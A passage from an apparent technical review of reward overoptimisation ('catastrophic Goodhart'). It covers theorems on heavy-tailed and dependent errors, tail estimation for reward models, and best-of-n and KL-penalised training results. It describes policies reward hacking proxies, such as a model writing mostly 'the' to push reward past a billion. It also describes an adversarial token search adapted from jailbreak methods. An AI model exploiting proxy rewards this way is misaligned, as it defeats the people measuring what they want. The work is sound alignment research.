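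How strongly selection favours better outputs depends on the tail of the error. An output with a true reward of 5 passes a threshold t if its error is at least t − 5, while an output with a true reward of 0 needs an error of at least t. If the probability that the error exceeds x is proportional to x^(−3), the better output is 8 times as likely to pass a threshold of 10. At a threshold of 1,000, it is only 1.5% more likely to pass, so selection hardly favours it. If the error instead follows a standard normal distribution, the better output is already about 4 × 10^16 times as likely to pass at a threshold of 10.

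To prove Theorem 5, Kwa and colleagues have to rule out ways of reaching a high total other than a large error X. The true reward V might supply nearly all of the total, or X and V might each supply a moderate amount. They exclude the second case by assuming that X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent draws from such a distribution is very large, one draw almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. They exclude the first case by assuming that the tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. An output that reaches the threshold t through true reward alone has a V of about t, so even a 1/t probability of such outputs would contribute noticeably to the average V.

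Under these premises, the average true reward returns to the base policy's average. It can't fall below that while V and X are independent, because a higher true reward always makes an output more likely to be selected. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n and any other method that reweights outputs by an increasing function of the proxy reward. If such a method lowers the average true reward below the base policy's level, the error must depend on the true reward.

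Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with made-up distributions, giving the true reward a standard deviation of 2 and, in most cases, the error a standard deviation of 1. With a normal error, the true reward kept rising up to n = 65,536. With heavy-tailed errors, it rose and then fell, peaking at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations and near the upper end of the tested range in the sixth. These positions are approximate because they ran only 100 trials per setting. With a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite mean, selection never raised the true reward noticeably. The simulations show roughly where the peak occurs, which Theorem 5 doesn't because it only describes the limit.

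### Correlation among the highest scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang approach the same model through correlation. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, they take the outputs with the highest proxy scores and compute the correlation between proxy and true reward within that group. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation approaches zero, so that further optimisation is useless, and strong if it turns negative, so that further optimisation does harm. They keep the error independent of the true reward in these cases:

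| True reward | Error | Correlation among top scorers | Average true reward of top scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Exactly zero past some threshold | Rises, then stays constant |
| Normal | Normal | Falls to zero very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to the base level |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

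The exponential case lies on the border between Theorems 5 and 6. An exponential error is memoryless, meaning that once it exceeds a threshold, the expected excess is the same however high the threshold is. Raising the threshold further therefore doesn't change the distribution of true rewards, so selection keeps the gains it has already made but adds no more.

For a bounded true reward and a power-law error, the decline can begin early. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that it starts when the selected fraction falls to about the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the true reward's. If proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.99, that fraction is about 14%. The rule doesn't carry over to other distributions. When they also gave the true reward a power-law tail, with a ratio of 1/256, the correlation turned negative only within about the top one in 4 million.

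El-Mhamdi and Hoang also claim that, when both quantities follow power laws, the correlation turns negative whenever the error has the thicker tail, but their own formula does not support this. The sign depends on a constant that they state is positive, but it is positive only if the exponents of the two densities differ by more than 1. For example, if the density of the true reward falls as x^(−4) and that of the error falls as x^(−3.5), the correlation stays positive, and the average true reward of the top scorers grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the threshold. A heavier tail on the error is therefore not enough for catastrophic Goodhart. The correct condition is the one in Theorem 5, that the two tails differ by more than a factor of t.

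Theorem 5 also settles a case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang could examine only numerically, in which the true reward is uniform and the error is log-normal. Their calculations suggested that the true reward rises, falls and then rises to a new high, although they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. A log-normal error is subexponential, so the average true reward must eventually return to 0.5, which means that it falls again if the second rise is real.

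*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "weak" and "strong" differently from the 2024 paper. It defines the law by the average true reward as well as the correlation. The law is strong if the true reward falls to its minimum, and weak if the true reward only stays below its maximum. The paper adds a benign form, in which the correlation fades but the true reward keeps rising, as in the normal case above. A power-law error that returns the true reward to the base level therefore counts as strong in the 2024 paper and weak in the 2025 one.

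Outcomes can be worse when the error depends on the true reward. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true reward, but has a thicker tail where the true reward is lower. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from outputs with very low true reward, and the average true reward of the top-scoring outputs goes to minus infinity.

### Why best-of-n limits the proxy reward

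Theorem 1 holds because making a rare event vastly more likely can add very little to the KL divergence. Moving 1 in 100,000 outputs above a score of a million multiplies the probability of such scores by 10^13, but this adds only the logarithm of that factor to the KL divergence, weighted by 1 in 100,000. Best-of-n can't raise probabilities this way, since it makes no output more than n times as likely.

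With the same tail of x^(−3), best-of-1,000 raises the average proxy reward by about 12, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. The policy from Theorem 1 raises it by 15, at 0.0003 nats. Under a KL limit loose enough to allow best-of-1,000, other policies can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, turn this difference into general bounds. They assume that the probability of a reward beyond x falls at least as fast as

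2 · exp(−(x/K)^θ),

where K sets the scale and θ sets the thickness of the tail. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal tails and a θ of 1 to exponential ones, while tails with θ below 1 can be heavy. Under this assumption, the proxy reward of best-of-n grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ). If P(X > x) = exp(−√x), so that θ is 1/2, the best of 1,000 samples scores about 58 on average, compared with 2 for a single sample. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe failure that KL-regularised training allows.

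They also propose replacing KL divergence in training with Rényi divergence of some order α > 1,

D_α(P ‖ Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_P[(P/Q)^(α−1)],

which approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1. At higher orders, a large ratio P/Q is expensive even if it affects few outputs. In the earlier example, moving 1% of outputs above 1,000 costs 11.5 nats at order 2, and moving 1 in 100,000 above a million costs 18.4. The more extreme policy now costs more, whereas under KL divergence it cost less. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget puts a finite limit on the gain in proxy reward. For large budgets, this limit grows roughly as the budget raised to the power 1/θ.

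Their assumption excludes power laws such as x^(−3), whose tails are thicker than any that θ allows. At order 2, however, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a limit for every distribution with a finite variance, including this one:

gain in mean ≤ √(e^(D₂) − 1) · standard deviation.

All these bounds prevent the proxy reward from going to infinity at a fixed budget, but they don't guarantee that the true reward rises. When the error is heavy-tailed, best-of-n can still lose the true reward it first gained, as simulations by Kwa and colleagues illustrate.

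Zhang and colleagues tested the effect using a stronger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a proxy reward, made heavy-tailed by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, the stronger reward model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and levelled off. But they used the same penalty coefficient throughout, and Rényi divergence above order 1 is never smaller than KL divergence. The Rényi penalty was therefore at least as large as the KL penalty for any given policy, which may explain part of the difference.

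Raising scores to a power in this way keeps their order, so best-of-n would choose the same answers before and after. For a method that uses the size of the score, whether the proxy reward is heavy-tailed depends partly on the scale that engineers choose. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, and that engineers can sometimes get one by rescaling a heavy-tailed reward. Rescaling does harm when the extreme values are real. For example, if a trading system's rewards are capped, a loss far beyond the cap is penalized no more than a loss at the cap.

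### From the existence of a policy to the result of training

With a heavy-tailed proxy reward, E[U] − β·KL has no maximum for any β because, by Theorem 3, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL penalty. Training then has no optimal policy to approach, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics. The KL divergence might shrink to zero, which would give catastrophic Goodhart. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence both grow without limit, and then the true reward might grow too.

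The scores of real reward models are bounded, however, so an optimal policy does exist, but it need not resemble the policies in Theorem 3. In the earlier toy case, a string of gibberish has a probability of one in a trillion and a proxy score of one million. Because the optimal policy weights outputs by e^(U/β), it produces almost nothing but gibberish when β is below roughly 36,000, and its KL divergence is then about 28 nats. Policies that produce the gibberish once in a thousand times score well, but they are far from the optimum.

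Kwa and colleagues still expect catastrophic Goodhart in some common set-ups with heavy-tailed error, such as training with a cap on KL divergence or with a penalty that engineers adjust to hold it at a target. They argue that an optimiser with a fixed amount of KL divergence will use it to reach extreme scores instead of improving quality. The earlier numbers support this. Suppose quality is a unit normal, the cap is 0.15 nats and the optimiser can reach errors above a million with the x^(−3) tail. If it uses the KL divergence to improve quality, proxy reward rises by about 2 points per nat near the cap. If it uses the KL divergence to reach extreme errors, the rate is about 40,000 points per nat. The policy with the highest proxy reward under the cap therefore gives up nearly all the improvement in quality.

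Another such set-up passes the average proxy reward through a function with an upper limit before subtracting the KL penalty. Once the reward term is close to that limit, the objective can improve only by reducing the KL divergence. Theorem 3 shows that this is possible without losing proxy reward, and Theorem 2 implies that the gains in true reward then disappear if the true reward is light-tailed.

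Both arguments assume an optimiser that can find the extreme outputs. A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* objected that a model would probably have to produce some of these outputs during training to learn them, and that scores large enough to change the policy would be easy to spot as outliers. The post had said it was impossible to tell such a policy from the base policy by watching its actions. One author responded by changing "impossible" to "difficult", and added that the main worry was future training methods that people can't inspect so easily.

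## Are the errors of neural reward models heavy-tailed?

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested look light-tailed. If their errors are light-tailed too, the theorems on catastrophic Goodhart don't apply to them. But the tests measured the proxy reward instead of the error, and a sample of scores can't show how the distribution behaves far above the highest score in the sample.

### How to measure a tail

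A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted score against the reference distribution's value at the same rank. If the two have the same shape, the points lie on a straight line. When the reference is exponential, the top of the plot flattens for a tail thinner than exponential and keeps getting steeper for a heavy tail.

The Hill estimator turns the tail into a number. It assumes that above some cut-off the probability of exceeding x falls as x^(−1/κ), a power law. The logarithm of the ratio between a score and the cut-off then has an average of κ. The estimator takes the K highest scores, uses the next one down as the cut-off, and computes

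κ̂ = (1/K) Σ log(x_(i) / x_(K+1)).

A tail of x^(−3) has κ = 1/3. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) explains the trade-off in choosing K. A small K uses only the extremes but gives a noisy estimate, with a standard error of about κ/√K. A large K includes scores from the body of the distribution, where the power law fails. The usual remedy is to plot the estimate for many values of K and look for a range where it is roughly constant.

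The estimator gives a positive number even when the data don't follow a power law. For 30,000 draws from an exponential distribution, the largest 300 would give an estimate of about 0.18, close to the 0.20 expected for a power law x^(−5). Adding 10 to every draw would lower the estimate to 0.06. The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so the estimate for those scores depends on an arbitrary choice.

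A deeper problem is that a sample can be too small to include rare outputs that training would produce. An output with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the base policy has a 74% chance of never appearing in 30,000 draws. A training run that samples a million answers would produce it about ten times, even at the base policy's rate. Raising its frequency to one in a hundred answers would require a KL divergence of only 0.06 nats from the base policy.

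*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes this limit exact for best-of-n. Suppose that, outside the top fraction δ of scores, answers at the same score rank have the same average true reward under two reward models. Then the average true reward of their best-of-n answers differs by at most nδ times the range of the true reward. If δ is 1 in 10,000, the difference for best-of-32 is at most 0.32% of the range, which few experiments could detect. At n = 100,000, almost every selected answer comes from that top fraction. So no finite pool of answers can rule out a decline in true reward at larger n.

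### The tests on two reward models

Kwa and colleagues chose two open reward models that did reasonably well on a standard benchmark. They were a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project, built on Pythia, and Starling 7B-alpha, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Texts scored | What the plots showed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens | Roughly normal |
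| Starling 7B | 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens | Slight right skew and a tail heavier than normal; the exponential plot fits either a light or a heavy tail |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, written by Llama 7B-chat | Left skew, roughly normal; the exponential plot bends downwards |

In the ambiguous case, the Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Taken at face value, 0.20 implies a power law x^(−5), but the exponential example shows that a light tail could produce the same estimate. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the texts from Llama because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than a generator of random tokens. For those texts the Hill estimate never settled, so they found no evidence of a heavy tail. However, each text started from five random tokens, whereas a deployed model would start from a user's question.

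Random sampling is inefficient for finding extreme scores, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for them by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. They used a faster version of a method for finding strings that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. After 1,000 rounds, the best string of 133 tokens scored 2.24 on Starling, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. Llama's log-probability of writing that string was −1,340, or about 1 in 24,000 per token on average.

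A policy that writes this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence from Llama of about

0.01 × (1,340 + log 0.01) ≈ 13.35 nats,

and its average proxy reward rises by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.026. This is a terrible bargain. For the same 13.35 nats, a policy could write only texts that score in Llama's top 1 in 630,000. If the scores are roughly normal, those average nearly five standard deviations above the mean.

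Catastrophic Goodhart requires a large gain in reward for almost no KL divergence. For a policy to raise its average reward by one point with 0.1 nats of KL divergence, a string as improbable as the one Kwa and colleagues found would have to score about 13,000 points above average, and theirs scored 2.6 above. This calculation overstates the minimum KL divergence needed, because it considers only one string. If many other strings score as high, a policy could spread its probability over all of them and get the same gain with less divergence. Kwa and colleagues also point out that they searched only a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and that a stronger optimiser might find much higher scores.

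### From the proxy reward to the error

The theorem on thresholds is about the tail of the error, but these tests measured the tail of the proxy reward. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed proxy reward as a strong sign of light-tailed error. This inference is sound if the true reward is bounded. For example, if the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error differs from the proxy reward by at most 1, so the error is heavy-tailed exactly when the proxy reward is.

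If the true reward has no lower limit, the error can be heavy-tailed even when the proxy scores are not. Suppose an assistant gives a polished answer containing a lethal drug dose. The reward model scores it 2, like any other polished answer, but the true reward is −10,000, so the error is 10,002. If harms like this follow a power law, the error is heavy-tailed although every proxy score looks ordinary. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward and the error could both have heavy tails that cancel in the sum, but they consider it unlikely in practice. It may be more common than they expect in high-stakes uses. Optimisation would favour such answers no more and no less than other polished answers, because they receive the same scores.

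For tasks with an automatic checker, researchers can measure the error's tail directly, because every wrong answer has a true reward of 0 and so its whole score is error. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above x. The slope at high scores shows what kind of tail the error has. They didn't do this for real reward models, because their public dataset has only 32 answers per prompt.

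The newer papers cover more reward models. Gui and colleagues analyse 13 with up to 340 billion parameters, and Hsu and colleagues use four with 1.4 to 8 billion. But none of the three papers estimates the tail of the error for a real reward model. Starling dates from 2023, and its light-tailed scores are weak evidence about the much larger models that developers train today.

Whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed also depends on the base policy, so two developers who use the same reward model with different base policies could get different answers. Starling's scores, for example, were light-tailed on Llama's texts, but on random tokens it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed.

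### Rewards with an upper limit

A limited context puts an upper limit on every reward, as explained earlier, so strictly speaking none is heavy-tailed. Many training set-ups have a much lower limit. A pass/fail checker gives 0 or 1, and engineers sometimes clip rewards to a fixed interval. They may also subtract the average of each group of answers and divide by the group's standard deviation, as in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment. In a group of N answers, no score normalised this way can exceed √(N − 1). If seven answers score 3 and the eighth scores a million, the eighth gets a normalised score of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 4.

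An upper and a lower limit also rule out large gains at negligible KL divergence. If all rewards lie between a and b, a standard inequality gives

KL ≥ 2 · (gain in mean / (b − a))².

If scores range from 0 to 1, raising the average by 0.1 requires at least 0.02 nats. In the earlier toy case, where gibberish scores one million, the same formula would allow a gain of 1,000 points for as little as 0.000002 nats. A limit on scores therefore protects the designer only if it isn't far above the scores of ordinary answers.

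The limit theorems can therefore be good approximations even when scores have a maximum. If the probability of a score above x is x^(−3), up to a maximum of 1,000, only about one answer in a billion comes near the maximum. Best-of-n would behave as if there were no maximum until n reached the hundreds of millions, after which the theorems would no longer describe it.

Kwa and colleagues demonstrated such a case with gradient training. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO, using a small reward model's score as the true reward. The proxy reward was this score plus an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They didn't clip rewards, and they adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a fixed target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more "the"s than usual. Later its answers consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward passed one billion. Answers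 were limited to 256 tokens, so the proxy reward had a maximum, but it was too high to prevent this failure.

The experiment shows that a KL target doesn't prevent this failure when the error is extreme enough. It provides little evidence of how often real errors are that extreme, since Kwa and colleagues built the error themselves. The flaw was also easy to find, because ordinary text already contains "the" and each extra one raised the score. They note that clipping the rewards would have prevented the result.

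### A different meaning of "heavy-tailed"

Hsu and colleagues keep the vocabulary of tails but start from rewards between 0 and 1. They look at the gap between an answer's score r and the maximum, and assume that

P(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

They call the tail heavy if κ is large. With κ = 3, one answer in ten scores within 0.001 of the maximum. With κ = 0.1, which they consider a light tail, only about one in a thousand scores above 0.5. A heavy tail in this sense means that near-maximal scores are common, while in the theorems it means that the probability of very large scores falls more slowly than any exponential, so a result about one kind of tail doesn't carry over to the other.

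The Best-of-Tails method samples answers to a prompt and applies the Hill estimator to 1/(1 − r). It uses the resulting estimate of tail heaviness to decide how strongly to favour high scores. If the tail is light, it weights answers exponentially by score, because good answers are rare and worth pursuing. If the tail is heavy, it uses weights closer to linear, because many answers score near the top and their order may mostly reflect error.

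Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 samples per prompt, mainly on maths and multiple-choice questions. With best-of-n, true reward often fell at large n. Depending on the reward model and the task, Best-of-Tails beat the fixed strategies, matched best-of-n or stayed close to the cautious method. They also estimated κ for 500 separate prompts under one reward model and found that it ranged widely, from light tails to heavy ones. A single result for a whole reward model, like the one in the Starling tests, can therefore miss large differences between prompts.

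These estimates again describe the proxy reward, and they depend on the maximum that engineers set for its scale. If the scale ends at 1 but no answer can score above 0.9, every score is at least 0.1 below the maximum. With enough samples, the tail will then look light even if many scores cluster just below 0.9.

### Does a heavy tail predict a decline?

Gui and colleagues ask how much the tail of the error tells an engineer who will only ever use a limited n. They assume a bounded true reward and an independent error with density p(t), and define

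ψ(t) = −d/dt log p(t).

This is the drop in log-likelihood, in nats, from explaining a high score by one more unit of error instead of one more unit of true reward. For normal errors, the drop keeps growing with t, so a good answer becomes the only credible explanation of an extreme score. For exponential tails, it stays constant. For a power law, it falls towards zero, so an extreme score carries no information about quality. These differences explain why, as described above, the true reward keeps rising with normal errors, levels off with exponential tails and returns to the base policy's average with a power law.

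They checked this in 162 simulated settings, which combined three distributions of true reward, nine kinds of error and six levels of correlation between proxy and true reward. Each setting used 20,000 sets of 512 candidate answers. The heavy-tailed errors all followed Student's t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, whose tail falls as x^(−ν). The table covers the 54 settings with a uniformly distributed true reward.

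| Error | Heavy-tailed? | True reward up to n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | Keeps rising |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | No | No decline; mostly a plateau |
| Normal noise scaled by the true reward | No | Keeps rising |
| Student's t, ν = 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 | Yes | Declines in all 24 cells |
| Student's t, ν = 10 | Yes | No clear decline; close to the transition |
| Student's t, ν = 30 | Yes | Keeps rising |

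A third of the cells with Student's t errors showed no clear decline, although theory guarantees one eventually. At large n, the advantage over the base policy shrinks roughly as n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30. For ν = 30, it doesn't fall to 0.08 until n is about 10^32.

The peak comes at a smaller n. Gui and colleagues roughly estimate that it falls near n = 1/P(T > √ν), where T follows the t distribution. This gives 11 for ν = 3 and 26 for ν = 5, close to their exact calculations. For ν = 30 it gives about 300,000, far more samples than anyone would normally draw for one answer. Better proxies also delay the decline. With ν = 2.5, raising the proxy's correlation with the true reward from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32 and reduced the true reward lost by n = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations.

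Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. In 12 further cells, the errors were normally distributed, but their spread depended on the true reward. When worse answers had more variable scores, the true reward declined in four of six cells, and the largest decline took it below the base policy's average. The highest scores went to the worst answers because their errors had the widest spread.

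Results from real reward models support the same conclusion. Gui and colleagues combined the 13 reward models with five tasks, for 65 pairs, and compared the top-scoring eighth of answers with the average answer. The top answers were worse in six pairs, all on programming problems. One of the six involved Starling 7B-alpha, the model whose scores on Llama's texts had looked light-tailed. On these problems, choosing the answer it scored highest out of 32, instead of a random one, lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. A reward model's scores can therefore look light-tailed, and selecting by them can still make answers worse, if the model scores wrong programs above right ones.

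The spread of the top scores also didn't predict where a limit on n would help. On a measure of predictive accuracy where guessing scores 0.5, the spread scored 0.36, compared with 0.98 for the quality of top-scoring answers and 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy. The two successful predictors require known correct answers, so they can't be computed from the score distribution alone. But there were only nine cases to predict, and the spread is a cruder measure than a fitted tail.

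### Rewards such as profit

This evidence concerns reward models, but future systems may train on real-world quantities. A company could, for instance, train a trading or sales agent directly on profit. Kwa and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that financial returns are heavy-tailed and that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors.

A heavy-tailed reward need not have a heavy-tailed error. If a company wants profit and measures it accurately, the proxy reward equals the true reward, so the error is zero even when profits are heavy-tailed. If there is some error, the theorem on thresholds still requires the true reward to have a much lighter tail than the error. That condition could fail if an agent's real profits follow a power law.

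The objection is right when profit is a proxy for something with a lighter tail, such as benefit to customers, or when the accounts can be wrong by enormous amounts. For example, a bug in a market simulator could credit an agent with a billion dollars, and measurements on Starling are not evidence against errors like this. Engineers can clip the reward, as researchers did for Atari games by limiting each change in score to between −1 and 1, but if they clip profit, the agent gets the same penalty for every loss beyond the limit.

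## Is a proxy's error independent of what is wanted?

Besides a condition on the tail of the error, the threshold theorems assume that the error is independent of the true reward. This means that knowing an output's true reward would not help you predict how large its error is.

For a maths problem with a true reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, independence means that the proxy scores of right answers have the same distribution as those of wrong answers, shifted up by exactly 1. The two distributions therefore have the same spread and tails, which anyone with a set of marked answers can check.

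Independence is stronger than a lack of correlation. Some dependence is harmless and comes only from the choice of units. For example, if the proxy is twice the true reward, the error equals the true reward, but optimising the proxy works perfectly. Halving the proxy removes this dependence, but rescaling doesn't remove the dependence that arises when errors are more variable for some outputs than for others.

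A learned reward model should have errors of that second kind. Engineers fit it to comparisons between sampled answers, so it will tend to be more accurate on common kinds of answer than on rare ones, and rare kinds may be better or worse than average. Annotators may also reject an obviously wrong proof and praise a subtly wrong one, which spreads out the scores of wrong proofs. Some features affect both the score and the answer's quality. Padding, for example, can raise the score and make the answer worse. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence "seems to be violated in practice".

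In at least one case, the proxy's error is clearly not independent of what is wanted. On some programming problems, as described earlier, picking the answer Starling scored highest out of 32 gave fewer correct programs than picking at random. Independent error can't produce that result, for the reason given with Theorem 5.

### An unbiased proxy with light tails can still fail

Kwa and colleagues show by counterexample that the independence premise cannot be weakened to require only that the error average zero and be light-tailed at every level of true reward. In their example, the true reward V is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 where V lies between −1 and 1, and zero everywhere else, so the proxy scores the best and worst outputs perfectly.

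With a threshold of 10, an output outside the noisy band passes only if its true reward is at least 10, which happens about once in 10^23 outputs. An output inside the band can pass by luck, and about 4 in 10 million outputs do. Almost everything that passes is therefore a mediocre output with a large error.

The average true reward of the selected outputs tends to 1 as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues mistakenly state that it returns to 0, the base policy's average. With normal noise, better outputs within the band are still more likely to pass. At a threshold of 10, an output with V = 1 is about 12 times as likely to pass as one with V = 0, and this ratio grows without limit as the threshold rises. Numerical integration gives the following averages.

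| Threshold on proxy reward | Average true reward of selected outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 1 |

The example still shows overoptimisation without any heavy tail or bias, since average true reward falls by more than half between thresholds of 1 and 4. If the noise had the same variance at every level of V, the average at a threshold of 10 would be about 2.1 and would keep rising. Making the proxy perfect for the best outputs lowers the average because it removes the positive errors that had helped those outputs pass the threshold.

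A small change makes the outcome worse than no optimisation. If the noisy band instead runs from −3 to −1, the same reasoning gives a limit of −1, one standard deviation below the base policy.

### Why do light-tailed rewards still lead to overoptimisation?

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured look light-tailed. If their errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, overoptimisation shouldn't happen. Yet Gao and colleagues observed it with ordinary learned reward models. This apparent conflict is why it matters whether the errors are independent.

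Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between the error and what is wanted explains the discrepancy. A policy may reach high error by triggering features of the reward model that people dislike, so that high error coincides with bad outputs. They suggest trying to build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. They also leave two other explanations open. A better search might find heavy tails in the open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while the open ones don't.

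Both alternatives could be true, but if the error is independent, neither can explain why the true reward would fall below the base policy's. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) report such a fall in *Correlated Proxies*. They trained a language model to score well on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The base policy scored 16.37 on the larger model. After training with no penalty for moving away from it, the median score over five runs was 9.16.

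This doesn't quite prove dependence, because independence rules out such a fall for a kind of reweighting that a policy gradient only approximates. The programming results don't have this weakness, because they come from plain best-of-n. I think dependence is probably the main explanation, and heavy tails may also contribute.

 

### Right answers against wrong answers

Tasks with an automatic checker illustrate how a proxy's error can depend on what is wanted. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between right and wrong answers. Best-of-n picks a right answer only if at least one right answer outscores every wrong one.

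Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), so the standard deviations matter more relative to the means as n grows. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the accuracy of the highest-scoring answer first rises with n and then falls towards zero. It falls even though both distributions are light-tailed, because their standard deviations differ. They would be equal if the proxy's error were independent of whether the answer is correct.

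Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point:

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 3,000 when the spread gap is 0.25 and about 7 when it is 0.5. Doubling the spread gap divides the exponent by four, so small errors in measuring the spreads lead to very large errors in n*.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover rather than the exact best n. It matched the optimum well in their simulations, but it can be far off. In the first example, where σ_c = 1 and half of all answers are correct, accuracy peaks at about 74% near n = 30 and has already dropped to about 64% by n = 3,000, so sampling up to n* would lose much of the gain.

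Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases. In 71%, right answers had the higher average and wrong answers' scores varied more, the combination that eventually leads to decline. One exception was Skywork's 4-billion-parameter Qwen reward model on competition maths, where right answers' scores varied more.

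The 71% doesn't mean that accuracy would fall in 71% of cases at the values of n people use. For one Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, the reported averages on grade-school maths give an n* of about 120. On competition maths answered by a weaker language model, the two spreads are nearly equal, and n* exceeds 10^80. Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some problems falls sharply. With the same reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, but it fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where reward hacking occurred.

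Measuring the means and spreads requires answers marked right or wrong. Yano and colleagues also propose a rule for stopping early that needs no marks. It fits two normal curves to the scores and assumes that the curve with the higher mean belongs to the right answers. At n = 8,192, this raised accuracy on the hacked problems from 4.9% to 8.6% and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. But real scores are often not normal. For the smallest Skywork model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of the sets of right answers and 23% of the sets of wrong ones. A poor fit matters most in the tail, because the selected answer comes from there when n is large.

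The same dependence also affects training with a KL penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true and a spurious part and shows that the spurious part adds an extra factor to the optimal policy. In the notation used here, the optimal policy gives true reward v a probability proportional to

P0(v) · e^(v/β) · m(v), where m(v) = E[e^(X/β) | V = v].

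Here P0 is the distribution under the base policy. If the error X is independent of V, m is the same for every v and drops out, which is why independent error did no harm in the repaired Theorem 4. In the example with a mean gap of 1 and spreads of 1 and 1.25, m increasingly favours wrong answers as β shrinks. The optimal policy's accuracy rises from 50% to about 71% at β = 0.56, returns to 50% at β = 0.28, and then falls towards zero.

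### Two solvable cases

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence altogether and work out two specific cases. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m on the proxy reward, the average true reward of the selected outputs is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They prove that this grows without limit if the true reward has a larger variance than the error. The formula shows that a weaker condition, a positive correlation between the proxy and the true reward, is enough, because the numerator a + c is their covariance. The earlier counterexample to Theorem 4, with an error of −2V, has a = 1, b = 4 and c = −2, and the formula correctly gives −m.

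Anyone with marked outputs can estimate those variances. Joint normality is harder to establish, because it requires the relation between proxy and true reward to stay the same at scores that nobody has sampled. Without it, selection can lower the true reward over part of the range even when the proxy and true reward are positively correlated, as in the noisy-band example.

In the second case, the true reward has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error varies most among outputs with a low true reward. Across all outputs, the error follows a power law. As the threshold rises, the average true reward falls towards 0, the lowest possible value. If the error were independent of the true reward, the average could fall back to 1 but no lower.

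Majka and El-Mhamdi emphasise the surprising result that the average true reward falls faster as the threshold rises when the error has a lighter tail. The difference disappears when one compares equal fractions of outputs instead of equal thresholds. In their formulas, the average true reward is approximately equal to the fraction of outputs selected, so keeping the top 1% leaves an average of about 0.01 whether the power law is light or heavy. For somebody choosing n in best-of-n, the thickness of the tail therefore makes almost no difference here, and the dependence between the error and the true reward causes the whole fall. They acknowledge that in real settings people can observe neither the goal nor the error directly.

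### A guarantee based on correlation

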